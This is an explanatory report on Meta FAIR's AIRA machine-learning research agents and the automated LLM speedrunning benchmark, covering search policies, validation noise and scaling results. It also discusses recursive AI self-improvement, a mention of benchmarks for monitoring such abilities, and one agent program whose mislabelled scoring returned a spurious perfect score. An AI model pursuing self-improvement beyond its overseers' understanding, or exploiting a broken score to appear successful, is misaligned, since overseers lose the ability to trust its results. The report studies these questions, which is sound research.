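# Meta FAIR's agents for automating machine learning research: AIRA and the LLM speedrunning benchmark

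## Why Meta built agents to do machine learning research

Most machine learning research is done by running experiments in code. A researcher writes a script that trains a model, runs it, checks the score, changes something and runs it again. In mid-2025, researchers at Meta's Fundamental AI Research (FAIR) lab published two papers about AI agents that take over this loop.

Toledo, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2025), in *AI Research Agents for Machine Learning*, tried to find out which parts of an agent account for its results by testing agents on past contests from Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the best predictive model for a dataset. They named their agents AIRA and the open-source software that runs them AIRA-dojo. Zhao, Magka and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark*, set a narrower task. A community of programmers had cut the time needed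 to train a copy of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, from 45 minutes to less than 3. The benchmark tested whether agents could reproduce those speedups one by one, with or without a description of what the humans had changed.

Eighteen people are listed as authors on both papers. FAIR worked with University College London and Örebro University in Sweden on the first paper, and with the University of Edinburgh on the second. The printed affiliations do not link the work to any one Meta office. Yoram Bachrach, the last-listed author of both papers, gives "Meta (FAIR in London)" as an employer, and Meta's job advertisement *Research Engineer* was for a post at FAIR London researching language-model agents. Neither source shows where the rest of the team worked. Several of the eighteen, including Raileanu, had already built MLGym, a framework for research agents.

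### The agent both teams started from

A language model on its own only produces text. To do research, it needs a program that chooses its prompts, runs the code it writes and keeps the useful results. Zhao and colleagues call this program a scaffold, and the scaffold and model together a research agent. The model inside the agent is called the backbone model.

Both Meta teams built on AIDE, an agent from the company Weco AI. *AIDE* (Jiang, Schmidt and colleagues, 2025) treats machine learning engineering as a search through possible programs. Starting from an empty script, the scaffold prompts the model for several independent drafts, each a short plan followed by a complete Python program, then runs them and records their scores. A fixed rule then determines each next step. If a program has crashed, the model receives the error log and tries to repair the code, up to a set number of attempts.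 Otherwise, the scaffold takes the best working program and instructs the model to make exactly one change, such as using a different optimiser (the procedure that adjusts a model's weights during training), so that any change in the score can be traced to it. The programs form a tree, with each new program linked to the one it modifies. When the budget of steps runs out, AIDE returns the program with the highest score.

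AIDE's scaffold gives the model a summary of earlier attempts and their scores, along with a small preview of the data, rather than the whole history. Many other agents append every past step to the prompt until it is too long for the model to process at once.

Toledo and colleagues divide this design into operators and a search policy. Drafting, debugging and improving are operators, the steps that produce a new program. The search policy decides which program to work on next. AIDE's policy is greedy, meaning it picks the best program so far. This division lets an experimenter change one component while holding the other fixed.

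AIDE was a strong baseline. Jiang and colleagues found that AIDE, using GPT-4 Turbo, beat an average of 51% of human entrants across 16 Kaggle contests on tabular data. A person working with ChatGPT beat 41%, and H2O, a conventional tool for automating machine learning, beat 35%.

The agent guides its search with a score it can compute itself, but a different score determines its final result. Suppose a contest supplies 1,000 X-ray images with diagnoses and withholds the diagnoses for another 500. The agent trains a model on 800 of its images and checks the model's predictions on the other 200. The model gets 88% right, which is its validation score. The organisers then check its predictions for the 500 images and find 84% right, which is its test score. The four-point difference is the generalization gap. Such a gap tends to appear when an agent tries many programs, because the best of fifty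 wins partly by happening to suit those particular 200 images.

### Would automated research speed up AI?

A good Kaggle score is a modest thing in itself. Interest in research agents owes much to an older argument. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good wrote that an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, point out that it need not follow, even with AI research fully automated, if ideas become harder to find or some input runs short. For today's agents the argument needs four premises:

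1. Agents can carry out an experiment that someone has described to them.
2. Agents can find improvements that nobody has described to them.
3. The improvements accumulate, each one working on top of those before it.
4. The computing that experiments need does not cancel the gain.

The Meta papers test three research abilities. Reproducing a training speedup from a description tests whether an agent can carry out a known experiment. Attempting the same task without the description, or entering a Kaggle contest, tests whether it can find improvements on its own. Starting each step of the speedrun from the agent's own previous code tests whether it can build on its earlier work. These conditions favor agents because a program can mark every answer. *AI for Auto-Research* (Kong, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a survey of automated research up to June 2026, found AI strongest on structured, checkable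 tasks like these.

The argument for research agents may not require them to have good ideas of their own. Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of Anthropic argue in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that paradigm-shifting ideas arrive years apart, and that most progress in between consists of scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. If humans only chose directions while AI did everything else, research would still go much faster. But speeding up one part of a process usually makes another part the bottleneck, and they report that this has happened with human code review at Anthropic.

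Improvements can also stop accumulating for a less visible reason. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help with some parts of model training more than others, and so to produce spurts of progress. For example, a kernel (a low-level program for a graphics chip) that runs at 50% efficiency can at most double in speed. Once agents have made the easy gains, total progress depends on the parts they do not improve.

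Forethought, a research organisation, has made the most forceful published case for acceleration. It argues that if AI does the research, better algorithms produce more capable AI researchers and let the same chips run more of them. Those researchers then find further algorithms, without any new hardware. In *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* (2025), Davidson and Houlden estimate about a 60% chance that this process would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten.

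The main objection is that machine learning is empirical. Nobody can work out from an armchair which change to a training script will help, so someone has to run it, and running it takes chips. A million tireless researchers would queue for the same machines. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) gives this objection an exact form, borrowed from economics, before replying to it:

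$$Y = \left[\alpha K^{\rho} + (1-\alpha)L^{\rho}\right]^{1/\rho}$$

Here $Y$ is the speed of progress in AI software, $K$ is computing power, $L$ is the amount of thinking that goes into research, $\alpha$ sets the weight of each input, and $\rho$ measures how well one can substitute for the other. Suppose $\alpha$ is one half and $Y$, $K$ and $L$ all equal 1 today. If $\rho$ is negative and $L$ grows without limit while $K$ stays at 1, $L^{\rho}$ approaches zero and $Y$ can never exceed $0.5^{1/\rho}$. An estimate from American manufacturing corresponds to a $\rho$ of about −0.4, which caps the speed of progress at roughly six times today's, however much thinking is added. The cap is 32 times today's speed if $\rho$ is −0.2, and there is no cap if $\rho$ is zero.

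Forethought replies that factories are a poor guide. The manufacturing data cover changes of about a factor of two in the ratio of labour to capital, whereas the argument concerns changes of many orders of magnitude. The data also describe adding more workers, rather than cleverer or faster ones. I think the strongest point in the reply is that the scarce input is experiments rather than chips, since an algorithm that is twice as efficient allows twice as many experiments on the same chips.

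Forethought argues that over the past ten years the world could run fewer and fewer experiments near the size of the largest models, because training runs grew faster than the supply of chips, yet algorithms kept improving. This is its reply to the objection that only such experiments count and that greater efficiency does not make more of them possible. Forethought estimates that $\rho$ is between −0.2 and 0, and gives a 10–40% chance of an extreme outcome in which effective training compute grows by five orders of magnitude within a year without new hardware.

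There is little direct evidence on this point. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) estimated how far research labour can replace computing power at AI companies, and got opposite results from two models. In their baseline model, the two replace each other easily. When they accounted for the growing size of frontier experiments, they found almost no substitution. The answer therefore depends heavily on whether small experiments are informative about large models. In one encouraging case, participants in the GPT-2 speedrun invented an optimiser called Muon on a model of 124 million parameters, and Zhao and colleagues cite later work showing that it helps much larger models. But Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that the efficiency of pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, has improved about 1.5-fold a year at small scale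 and 2.5-fold at the frontier, so some gains may not show up in small experiments.

Cunningham and colleagues also tried to measure the whole feedback loop. In their model, acceleration sustains itself when the product of three quantities exceeds 1. The first is the return to research, which is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by that of research effort. Efficiency and effort have both roughly tripled each year, so the ratio is about 1. The second is how strongly AI capabilities respond to more efficient algorithms, about 6.5 on the scale they use. The third is how strongly research effort responds to more capable AI. It therefore has to exceed 1/6.5, or about 15% more research productivity for each point that models gain on a standard capabilities index. The economists estimate that it has been around 9% since coding agents appeared, based on engineers' reports of how much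 AI speeds them up. That makes the product about 0.6, so AI does help speed up its own development, but the acceleration would fade without more people and chips. They describe the calculation as very rough, and they think the return to research has been rising.

### What the Meta researchers say they are after

Zhao and colleagues mention "much speculation" that research agents may begin a loop of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, but they set themselves the "more modest goal" of finding out whether current agents can reproduce earlier findings on GPT-2. They call reproduction a necessary but not sufficient skill for an autonomous researcher. In their NeurIPS 2025 slides, also titled *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark*, they go a little further and propose that the task could help with "monitoring for recursive self improvement abilities".

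Their two-paragraph Appendix G lists the benefits as faster science in fields such as healthcare and climate, economic growth from new technology, and quicker research on AI safety and alignment. The risk it describes is that agents capable of open-ended AI research improve faster than people can understand the consequences of the agents' actions. The team writes that responsible deployment therefore requires parallel advances in monitoring, aligning and controlling such models. The appendix does not specify a level of ability at which the team would hold back an agent or its code.

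The AIRA team is bolder in the GitHub README for Facebook Research's *aira-dojo*. It presents the software as a way to speed up "hill-climbing on research capabilities", or steadily raising a score, "toward a fully automated AI research scientist", and adds that the software ran 1,000 agents in parallel for up to 120 hours. Meta's advertisement for the London post used similar language, seeking people to "sustainably accelerate our reach to human-level intelligence".

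These aims conflict somewhat, because a benchmark that lets outsiders watch for self-improvement also gives developers a score to improve, and both teams released their code publicly. Jakob Foerster, who co-wrote both papers, told the Sainsbury Wellcome Centre, a neuroscience institute, that making science accessible to everyone is the best way forward for AI safety at the moment.

### The argument in late 2026

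The leading laboratories now report that AI does a good deal of their research work. Anthropic gives each new model a test much like the speedrun, in which the model must make code that trains a small model run as fast as possible while still passing the same checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a threefold speedup in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold by April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. Anthropic cautions that the speedup depends on how inefficient the starting code is and does not carry over to real training runs. It also reports that, as of May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged, and that humans were still better at choosing which problems matter. Cunningham and colleagues quote a July announcement by OpenAI that the share of its research compute going to internal coding inference had grown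 100-fold in six months. Anthropic co-founder Clark puts the chance that an AI model will fully train its successor by the end of 2028 at 60% or more, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026).

Members of the US Congress have responded by proposing bans. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar presented a bill that would permanently prohibit superintelligence and pause the most advanced AI development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had set safety rules. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, reported that violators could face up to 20 years in prison and that the bill was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress. Stan (2026), in *'Civilizational extinction risk'*, reported the same month that Representative Ro Khanna was planning a Human Control Over AI Act, which would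 ban self-improving AI until federal safeguards exist, with criminal penalties for violations.

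## AIRA: which parts of an agent improve its results in Kaggle competitions

An agent may score well because of its backbone model, its scaffold or just a faster computer. To tell these causes apart, Toledo and colleagues changed one component at a time and kept the Kaggle competitions the same.

### The contests and the software that runs them

The competitions come from *MLE-bench* (Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024), an OpenAI benchmark of 75 past Kaggle competitions on subjects from whale calls to taxi fares. Kaggle does not release its test answers, so a script splits the public training data into new training and test sets. An attempt succeeds if its test score would have won at least a bronze medal on the original human leaderboard, and the medal rate is the share of attempts that succeed. The best agent in the original study, AIDE with OpenAI's o1-preview, had a medal rate of 16.9%.

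Medals are a rough measure. *What Does It Take to Be a Good AI Research Agent?* (Audran-Reiss, Armengol-Estapé et al., 2025) notes that bronze goes to the top 40% in contests with fewer than 250 teams, but only to the top 10% in those with more than 1,000. The bronze threshold is often within 3% of the best score, so a small change in accuracy can decide a medal.

Results varied so much between runs that Toledo's team did its main experiments on MLE-bench Lite, the 22 simplest contests, and repeated each contest many times. Every run had one Nvidia H200 GPU for 24 hours, and each script was limited to four hours. The main backbone model was DeepSeek R1, which the team could run on its own servers because its weights are public. The team ran 20 seeds (independent repetitions) per contest with R1 and 10 with OpenAI's o3.

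AIRA-dojo, the software that runs the agents, puts each one in its own isolated container. Early agents had broken their Python installations by adding packages, and in a container an agent can only damage its own copy. The software also saves progress during runs, because a machine in a large cluster fails about once every 1,000 hours, and ten experiments with 100 agents each use 24,000 machine-hours a day.

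### An agent as a search

Toledo and colleagues define a research agent as a search through possible programs, with five parts:

1. A fitness function $\mathcal{F}$ gives each program a score between 0 and 1.
2. A selection policy $\pi_{\text{sel}}$ picks the existing program, or programs, to work on next.
3. A set of operators $\mathcal{O}$ turns the chosen programs into a new one.
4. An operator policy $\pi_{\text{op}}$ decides which operator to use.
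5. A termination rule $\tau$ ends the search.

AIDE fits this scheme. Its fitness function is five-fold cross-validation. Each program divides the training data into five parts, trains five times, leaving out a different part each time, and averages its scores on the left-out parts. The selection policy is greedy, and the operator policy is AIDE's fixed rule for when to draft, debug or improve. AIDE's summary of earlier attempts counts as a fourth operator, memory, which is handwritten code rather than a call to the model. The search stops when it runs out of time or reaches a maximum number of programs.

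### What AIRA changed

AIRA keeps AIDE's basic operators but changes their prompts in three ways. The first change adds a complexity cue based on how many offspring a program has. The prompt asks for a minimal idea when there are fewer than two, a moderate one when there are two or three, and an advanced one when there are five or more. (The published rule skips the case of exactly four.) Asking for minimal ideas first keeps the model from starting with an elaborate design that it cannot get to run.

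AIRA also limits the model's memory of earlier attempts. When the model drafts or improves a program, it sees only attempts made from the same starting point, so that it will try something different. When it debugs, it sees the whole chain of previous repairs, which stops it from undoing a fix and then redoing it. Finally, AIRA prompts reasoning models to think at length before they answer. Its operators produced about twice as much text per call as AIDE's.

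The evolutionary version of AIRA uses a new operator, crossover, which prompts the model to combine the best features of two working programs. This version keeps a small population of programs, picks parents with probability proportional to their fitness, produces new programs by improvement or crossover, and discards the weakest.

The other two versions use greedy search and Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), a method for deciding when to leave the current favourite and try a neglected branch. Starting from the root of the tree, MCTS repeatedly moves to the child with the highest value of

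$$Q(v) + c\sqrt{\frac{\ln N(u)}{N(v)}}$$

where $Q(v)$ is the average score of program $v$ and everything built from it, $N(v)$ is the number of visits to $v$, and $N(u)$ is the number of visits to its parent $u$. The constant $c$ sets the value of exploring, and AIRA uses 0.25.

Suppose the search has visited a parent 10 times. One child averages 0.8 after 6 visits, and another scored 0.7 on its only visit. The first gets $0.8 + 0.25\sqrt{\ln 10/6} = 0.955$ and the second gets $0.7 + 0.25\sqrt{\ln 10/1} = 1.079$. MCTS therefore picks the second, while a greedy policy would pick the first. A child's bonus shrinks each time it is visited, so if the second child still averages 0.7 after 6 visits, MCTS goes back to the first.

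When the search reaches a program with no children, the model writes five new versions of it. The search then uses their validation scores to update the average of every program above them in the tree. Classic MCTS estimates a position's value by simulating the rest of the game, but AIRA doesn't need to, because running the program already gives a score.

### Where the gains came from

On MLE-bench Lite the results break down like this:

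| Change | Backbone model | Medal rate before | Medal rate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run AIDE in AIRA-dojo | o1-preview | 35.2% | 45.9% |
| Replace AIDE's operators with AIRA's, keeping greedy search | DeepSeek R1 | 39.8% | 45.5% |
| Replace greedy search with MCTS, keeping AIRA's operators | DeepSeek R1 | 45.5% | about 47% |

The paper's abstract gives the best result as 47.7%. The rows cannot be added into one total, because the infrastructure test used a different model. o1-preview did better inside AIDE than either R1 or the newer o3. OpenAI withdrew it before the team could run it with any other agent, so its performance with AIRA's operators is unknown.

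The largest gain came from infrastructure, and some of that gain probably came from better hardware. On their GitHub page, *mle bench*, Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues recommend a default machine with an A10 GPU and 24 GB of GPU memory, which is far weaker than an H200. A faster chip lets an agent train bigger models and try more of them in 24 hours.

Some of these differences may be due to chance. When the team later ran a greedy agent on the Lite set with 20 seeds, the standard error was 1.5 points. If the R1 agents varied by about as much, the 95% confidence interval for a difference between two of them would extend roughly four points either way. The gains from infrastructure (10.7 points) and operators (5.7 points) are larger than that, but the gain from MCTS (about two points) is not. Other results don't consistently favour MCTS either. The greedy agent won more gold medals than the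 MCTS agent with R1, but fewer with o3. The interval also covers only variation between repeated runs on the same 22 contests, so the agents might rank differently on another 22.

Better search barely helped AIDE's original operators. Toledo and colleagues put them into the MCTS agent with $c$ set to 0, 0.25 and 0.75, and the medal rate hardly changed. Evolutionary search did not help either, and switching off AIDE's memory made almost no difference. The team concluded that the operators were the bottleneck. When it introduced AIRA₂, the 2026 successor, the team also cautioned that noisy validation scores confound comparisons of search policies.

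I find the case for the operators convincing, but the experiment changed the complexity cue, the memory and the reasoning prompt together, so it cannot show which of them helped. Since the new prompts doubled the model's output, some of the gain may come simply from more thinking.

### Which contests the agent won

The team then reran the greedy agent with o3 at high reasoning effort, on improved infrastructure that stored commonly used models locally. Its medal rate rose to 55.0% on the Lite set and reached 31.6% on all 75 contests, compared with 16.9% for AIDE with o1-preview. On a 30-contest subset, it won medals in 25.8% of attempts, while OpenAI reported 6% for its own agent with the same model. The scaffold can evidently make a large difference, although the two agents may also have had different hardware.

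The agent's medal rate varied widely between contests. Over 20 attempts at each, it won a medal every time in 5 contests, some of the time in 39, and never in 31. The 31 include dog breed identification, melanoma classification and New York taxi fare prediction, all from the Lite set, as well as harder contests such as reading ink from the carbonised Vesuvius scrolls and detecting breast cancer in scans. The 5 include spotting insults in social media comments and predicting volcanic eruptions.

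Flaws in the benchmark may explain some of the failures. The list of known problems with MLE-bench includes a catheter contest whose sample submission lacks columns and a tabular contest where the top score is barely above the median. The agent won no medals in either. Other contests leak their test answers, which could inflate results. The agent won no medals in two of these, gesture recognition and smartphone positioning, and won medals in 5% and 40% of attempts in two more, so it does not seem to have exploited the leaks routinely.

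The average medal rate per contest is 39% for contests dated 2021 or earlier and 8% for those from 2022 on. Contamination may explain the gap, since winning solutions to older contests have had more time to spread across the web and into the models' training data. Toledo and colleagues acknowledge that this may have influenced their results. But newer contests may also be harder, because human competitors had better tools and set higher scores, and the medal rates alone are not enough to separate the two explanations.

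Because of the 39 contests with mixed results, the team recommends running at least 10 seeds per contest and preferably 20, whereas MLE-bench recommends at least three. In leaf classification, for example, the agent won a medal in 45% of attempts. With three seeds, such an agent would win no medals about one time in six and win three about one time in eleven. If running 10 seeds for every contest is too expensive, the team prefers to run 22 contests 10 times each rather than 75 contests three times each, although the total number of runs is almost the same.

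### Do agents need varied ideas?

AIRA's complexity cue and restricted memory are both meant to make the model's ideas more varied. Audran-Reiss and colleagues, most of them also at FAIR, tested whether variety helps. They collected 11,000 runs on MLE-bench, using six backbone models and 264,000 GPU-hours, and looked at the kinds of machine learning model each agent planned to train in its first five drafts. They measured variety by Shannon entropy:

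$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

where $p_i$ is the share of drafts that use architecture $i$. An agent that always plans the same architecture has an entropy of 0, and one that divides its drafts evenly among four has an entropy of 2.

Agents with higher entropy won more medals, but this correlation could arise just because stronger models both have more varied ideas and write better code. The stronger models averaged 3.5 architectures in their first five drafts, and the weaker ones averaged 2.8. The scaffold also affected variety. With o3, two architectures accounted for 70% of AIDE's drafts, while four accounted for a similar share of the drafts from AIRA's greedy agent.

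The team therefore ran an experiment with R1 on the Lite contests, with 10 seeds. It removed the complexity cue and replaced the request for different ideas with an instruction to propose similar ones. The share of contests in which an agent tried at most two architectures rose from 40% to 70%. Medal rates fell by 6.9 percentage points for the greedy agent and 8.4 for the MCTS agent.

About half of that fall came from two contests on text normalisation, which means turning written text such as "$5" into its spoken form. The low-variety agents repeatedly tried to train a language model called T5 and ran out of time. The ordinary agents sometimes failed with T5 too, but they had other ideas to fall back on. Much of the benefit of variety therefore came from having alternatives when the agent could not carry out an idea, and this should matter less as models get better at coding. The experiment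 only reduced variety, so it gives no evidence that an agent with more variety than AIRA's default would do better.

Later evidence on whether diversity helps is mixed. In an early version of the benchmark *FML-bench* (2025), agents that explored more widely tended to do better than others with the same backbone model. In the 2026 version, with 324 runs, final results had essentially no correlation with the number of distinct kinds of solution an agent tried (0.012, where 1 would be perfect). That version measured variety across all the code an agent wrote, and the Meta study measured it across the first five plans, so the two results may not conflict. *Ground, Iterate, Trace* (Yu, Zou and colleagues, 2026), which shares four authors with the 2026 *FML-bench* paper, still cites the Meta study as evidence that diversity predicts performance on MLE-bench.

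### Tests by other researchers

In *MARS*, Chen, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues (2026) ran AIDE, AIRA and their own agent, MARS, on all 75 contests with the same models and hardware. The team works at Google and has an interest in its own agent doing well, but had no obvious reason to favour AIDE over AIRA. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, AIDE won medals in 23.1% of attempts, AIRA in 24.4% and MARS in 43.1%. With Gemini 3 Pro, the figures were 32.4%, 37.8% and 56.0%. AIRA beat AIDE with both models, but with only three runs per contest, either lead could be due to chance.

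In these figures, changing the scaffold helped more than changing the model. Moving AIRA to the newer Gemini added 13 points, and replacing AIRA with MARS on that same model added another 18.

MARS suggests that search and memory can matter after all, if the scaffold uses them differently. It splits its code into files, so the model can change one part without rewriting the rest. Its version of MCTS favours faster programs. If two programs get the same score, one that takes an hour gets a reward about 10% higher than one that takes four. Its memory records which code change seems to have caused each gain or loss, whereas AIDE's only summarises past attempts. On the Lite contests, Chen and colleagues found that this search beat both greedy search and ordinary MCTS, and that removing the memory made results much worse.

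Their paper also has evidence on contamination. They compared the code of medal-winning AIRA and MARS submissions with the top public notebooks for each contest, and no submission was more than 60% similar. This makes straightforward copying unlikely, but the models may still have learned from their training data which methods won.

AIRA did worse outside Kaggle. *FML-bench* (Zou, Lam and colleagues, 2026) compared six agents on 18 research tasks, such as making a model fairer or better at protecting private data. All the agents used GPT-5.4 and the same code editor, with 100 experiments per run. AIRA's MCTS agent tied for the lowest average improvement and won the fewest head-to-head comparisons. Autoresearch, which keeps a change only if it raises the validation score, nearly matched the winning agent, which uses a far more complex tree search.

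Greedy search did best on tasks where small changes often helped, and stalled where they rarely did. The researchers then built an agent that starts greedy and branches out once progress stops, and it beat all six. This fits the weak effect of MCTS in Meta's own experiments, because exploring takes time and helps only when the obvious improvements have run out.

AIRA's poor result is not conclusive. Zou and colleagues removed each agent's own code editor and supporting systems to make the comparison fair, which may have hurt some agents more than others. AIRA also made a larger share of its gains in the second half of its runs than any other agent did, so the limit of 100 experiments may have stopped it too early. In addition, Zhengyao Jiang, a co-author of the paper, created AIDE, which finished third.

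Newer agents score much higher than AIRA on MLE-bench. In mid-February 2026, the leaderboard on *mle bench* listed AIRA at 31.6%. The top entry, Disarray, had 77.8%, but its makers acknowledged using leaked test labels. The best entries not flagged for this, MLEvolve and PiEvolve, both had 61.3% and relied mainly on Gemini 3 Pro, a much newer model than the o3 used for AIRA's score.

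## Why longer AIRA runs stopped improving, and what the 2026 systems changed

AIRA's scores so far come from 24-hour runs. A useful research agent should also get better results with more time and hardware, but in 2025 AIRA could do so only up to a point.

### Validation scores rose while test scores levelled off

Toledo and colleagues calculated the medal rate AIDE would have had if they had stopped its runs after each hour. By AIDE's own validation scores, the rate rose for the full 24 hours, but on the test data it levelled off and then fell slightly.

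To measure the loss, the team used test scores, which no contestant has. When an agent searched as usual but the team picked its final program by test score, the medal rate rose by 9 to 13 percentage points, so the agents had often written a better program than the one they submitted. Using test scores to guide the whole search gave the MCTS and evolutionary agents no further benefit. It did help the greedy agents, bringing their total gains to 15 points for AIRA and 16.6 for AIDE, but picking the final program by test score accounted for more than 60% of those gains. Submitting the three programs with the highest validation scores and counting the best of them recovered about 10 points.

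The team then extended the runs to 90 hours on the Lite contests, with 10 seeds per contest. AIDE soon stopped improving. AIRA's greedy and MCTS agents improved at a similar pace until about hour 50, when the MCTS agent began to get worse. The greedy agent reached a medal rate of about 53%, six percentage points above the best 24-hour result, and then declined too, even though validation scores kept rising.

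Toledo and colleagues called this overfitting to the validation data. If so, longer searches make the problem worse.

### Was it really overfitting?

Several of the same researchers later gave a different explanation. In *AIRA₂*, Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues (2026) argued that the validation scores were too noisy. In the 2025 agents, each program made its own split of the training data and reported its own score. Suppose two programs are equally good, but one is tested on slightly easier images. It scores two points higher, and the search builds on it. If both programs are tested on the same images, an easy set helps them equally.

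AIRA₂ takes scoring out of the agent's hands. Before a run, the team splits the labelled data at random, once, and every program in every seed uses the same split:

- The agent trains its models on 80% of the data.
- A separate container scores each program on another 10%. The agent sees the score, which steers the search, but never the labels.
- The last 10% plays no part in the search. When time runs out, it decides which program to submit.

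This protocol, which the team calls Hidden Consistent Evaluation, allows a direct test of the overfitting explanation. If the search were overfitting the 10% that steers it, then choosing the final program by its score on those data should give worse and worse test results as the run goes on. Instead, test results improved for all 72 hours, and choosing with the untouched 10% made little difference. A perfect final choice would have added only about four percentile points. (Percentile rank is the share of human leaderboard entries a solution would have beaten.)

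When the team went back to self-reported scores, AIRA₂'s percentile rank was 56.8% at 24 hours and 56.3% at 72, compared with 71.8% and 76.0% under the new protocol. The effect is large either way, but these figures imply gains of 15.0 and 19.7 points, while the paper's text gives 13.0 and 18.4. The April 2026 revision did not fix the mismatch, which may come from uneven numbers of runs, since the medal rates in the results table fit 101 runs without the protocol and 90 with it.

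Self-reported scores can also be wrong. In one contest, agents had to predict which of two chatbot answers people preferred, or whether they called it a tie. One agent's program stored the true outcomes as text, such as "winner_model_a", but gave the scoring function the labels 0, 1 and 2. None of the labels matched the outcomes, so the function returned an error of 0.0, a perfect score, whatever the predictions were. A search that relies on such scores would keep this program as its best, because no later program could beat it.

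The evidence for noise is good, but indirect for the 2025 runs. The team tested self-reported scores in a new agent with a newer model, and performance plateaued, dropping only half a point, whereas the 90-hour runs had clearly declined. The protocol also fixes the splits, hides the labels and moves the scoring at once, so the experiment does not show which change helped most. Hambardzumyan and colleagues add that true overfitting could still appear as agents get more computing power.

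### Parallel workers and multi-step operators

The 2025 agents ran one program at a time on one GPU. In contests that need heavy training, such an agent can run only about 1 to 20 programs a day. AIRA₂ has eight workers, each with its own H200 GPU. As soon as a worker finishes, a central controller gives it a new job without waiting for the others. The job is usually to improve one existing program, but 15% of the time it is to combine two.

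The central program picks what to work on by rank. With $n$ programs in the running, the one at rank $r$, where 1 is the best, gets the weight

$$w(r) = (n+1-r)^{1/T}$$

A program's chance of being picked is its weight divided by the sum of all the weights. A lower $T$ makes the choice greedier, and AIRA₂ uses 0.2. With ten programs, this gives the best a 45% chance, the runner-up 27%, and the bottom five together only 2%. Ranks also stay comparable across contests, while raw scores have very different scales.

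Each operator in AIRA made a single call to the model. In AIRA₂, each operator is a ReAct agent, which reasons, runs a command, reads the output and repeats until it submits a program. This lets it inspect the data, try an idea on a small scale or fix a crash within one attempt.

A contest on predicting magnetic interactions between atoms shows how this can help. AIRA₂ had a promising neural network and added a second prediction target, which made the score worse. A greedy search would probably have dropped the idea. But according to the logs, training had taken only 15 minutes of the allowed nine hours, and the model was still improving. AIRA₂ trained a larger model for longer and reached a bronze-medal score, then borrowed a data-preparation step from a much weaker program and went on to reach gold. The 2025 greedy agent had won no medals in this contest in 20 attempts. AIRA₂'s three runs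 averaged a percentile rank of 78%, so the gold run was well above average.

To see what each part contributed, the team removed one at a time. These are the percentile ranks with Gemini 3.0 Pro as the backbone model, on the 30-contest subset of MLE-bench:

| Version | 3 hours | 24 hours | 72 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full AIRA₂ | 59.9% | 71.8% | 76.0% |
| One GPU | 41.3% | 56.8% | 63.5% |
| Single-call operators | 54.4% | 68.6% | 73.7% |
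| Workers start from scratch each time | 54.7% | 64.0% | 65.2% |
| Self-reported scores | 43.4% | 56.8% | 56.3% |

The standard errors are about four points. Much of that spread is there because some contests are far harder than others, which affects every version alike, so comparisons between versions are probably more precise than these errors imply. But the team planned only three seeds per contest, although it had earlier recommended at least 10.

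The multi-step operators made the least difference. Their lead over single-call operators shrank from 5.5 points at 3 hours to 2.3 at 72, when the medal rates were nearly equal at 61.1% and 60.0%. Hambardzumyan and colleagues conclude that single-call operators are slow rather than limited, because later attempts can use the error messages from earlier ones. They still call every component necessary in the abstract, which overstates the importance of multi-step operators. The result also weakens the 2025 conclusion that operators were the main bottleneck.

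Search looks more important than it did in 2025. Eight workers that never built on earlier programs ended up barely ahead of a single GPU that did. This comparison is between evolution and no search at all, so it does not show that evolution beats a greedy policy. AIRA₂ also chooses programs in a nearly greedy way.

### What more hardware buys

Eight GPUs also did better than one for the same total GPU time. After 24 GPU-hours, eight workers reached a percentile rank of 59.9%, compared with 56.8% for a single worker. The gap grew to 7.5 points at 144 GPU-hours.

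The team fitted a formula that predicts percentile rank $P$ from the number of hours $t$ and workers $N$:

$$P = 100\cdot\frac{g}{g+1}, \qquad g = 0.973\,\log_{10}(2.631t+1)\,\log_{10}(4.854N+1)$$

The paper doesn't specify the base of the logarithm, but base 10 matches its results. For one worker at 24 hours, $g = 0.973 \times 1.807 \times 0.767 = 1.35$, so $P$ is about 57%. For eight workers the last factor is 1.600, so $g$ is 2.81 and $P$ is about 74%. The measured values were 56.8% and 71.8%.

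Returns diminish quickly. Going from 8 workers to 16, or from 24 hours to 48, would raise the prediction only to about 77%. For a fixed budget of $C$ GPU-hours, the best number of workers is $\sqrt{2.631C/4.854}$. With 192 GPU-hours, the amount eight workers use in a day, that is about ten workers for 19 hours. With twice the budget, the best split is about 1.4 times as many workers, each running about 1.4 times as long.

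To test whether the formula carries over to another model, the team ran AIRA₂ on Gemini 3.1 Pro with one and two workers. They refitted two of the constants, kept the 4.854, and predicted the results for eight workers with a typical error of 3.6 points. The prediction for 72 hours is about 87%, but the actual figure was 83.1%, so the formula may overestimate results for long runs.

In some contests, extra time hardly helps AIRA₂. In one on detecting toxic comments without bias against particular groups, it beat about 8% of human entries after 3 hours and 8% to 9% after 72 hours, with either Gemini model.

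### How AIRA₂ compares with other agents

With Gemini 3.1 Pro, AIRA₂ reached a percentile rank of 81.5% at 24 hours and 83.1% at 72 hours, compared with 72.7% for its strongest rival. Much of that lead depends on the newer model, since AIRA₂ reached only 71.8% at 24 hours with Gemini 3.0.

Among agents using Gemini 3.0, AIRA₂ scored two points higher than MARS+, a version of Google's MARS that scored 69.9%. MARS+ used two GPUs, and most other rivals used one. By the formula, AIRA₂ would score about 66% with the 48 GPU-hours that MARS+ had. MARS+ also won medals in a larger share of its 24-hour attempts, 64.4% against 57.8% for AIRA₂. But AIRA₂ could train on only 80% of the labelled data, while its rivals had all of it.

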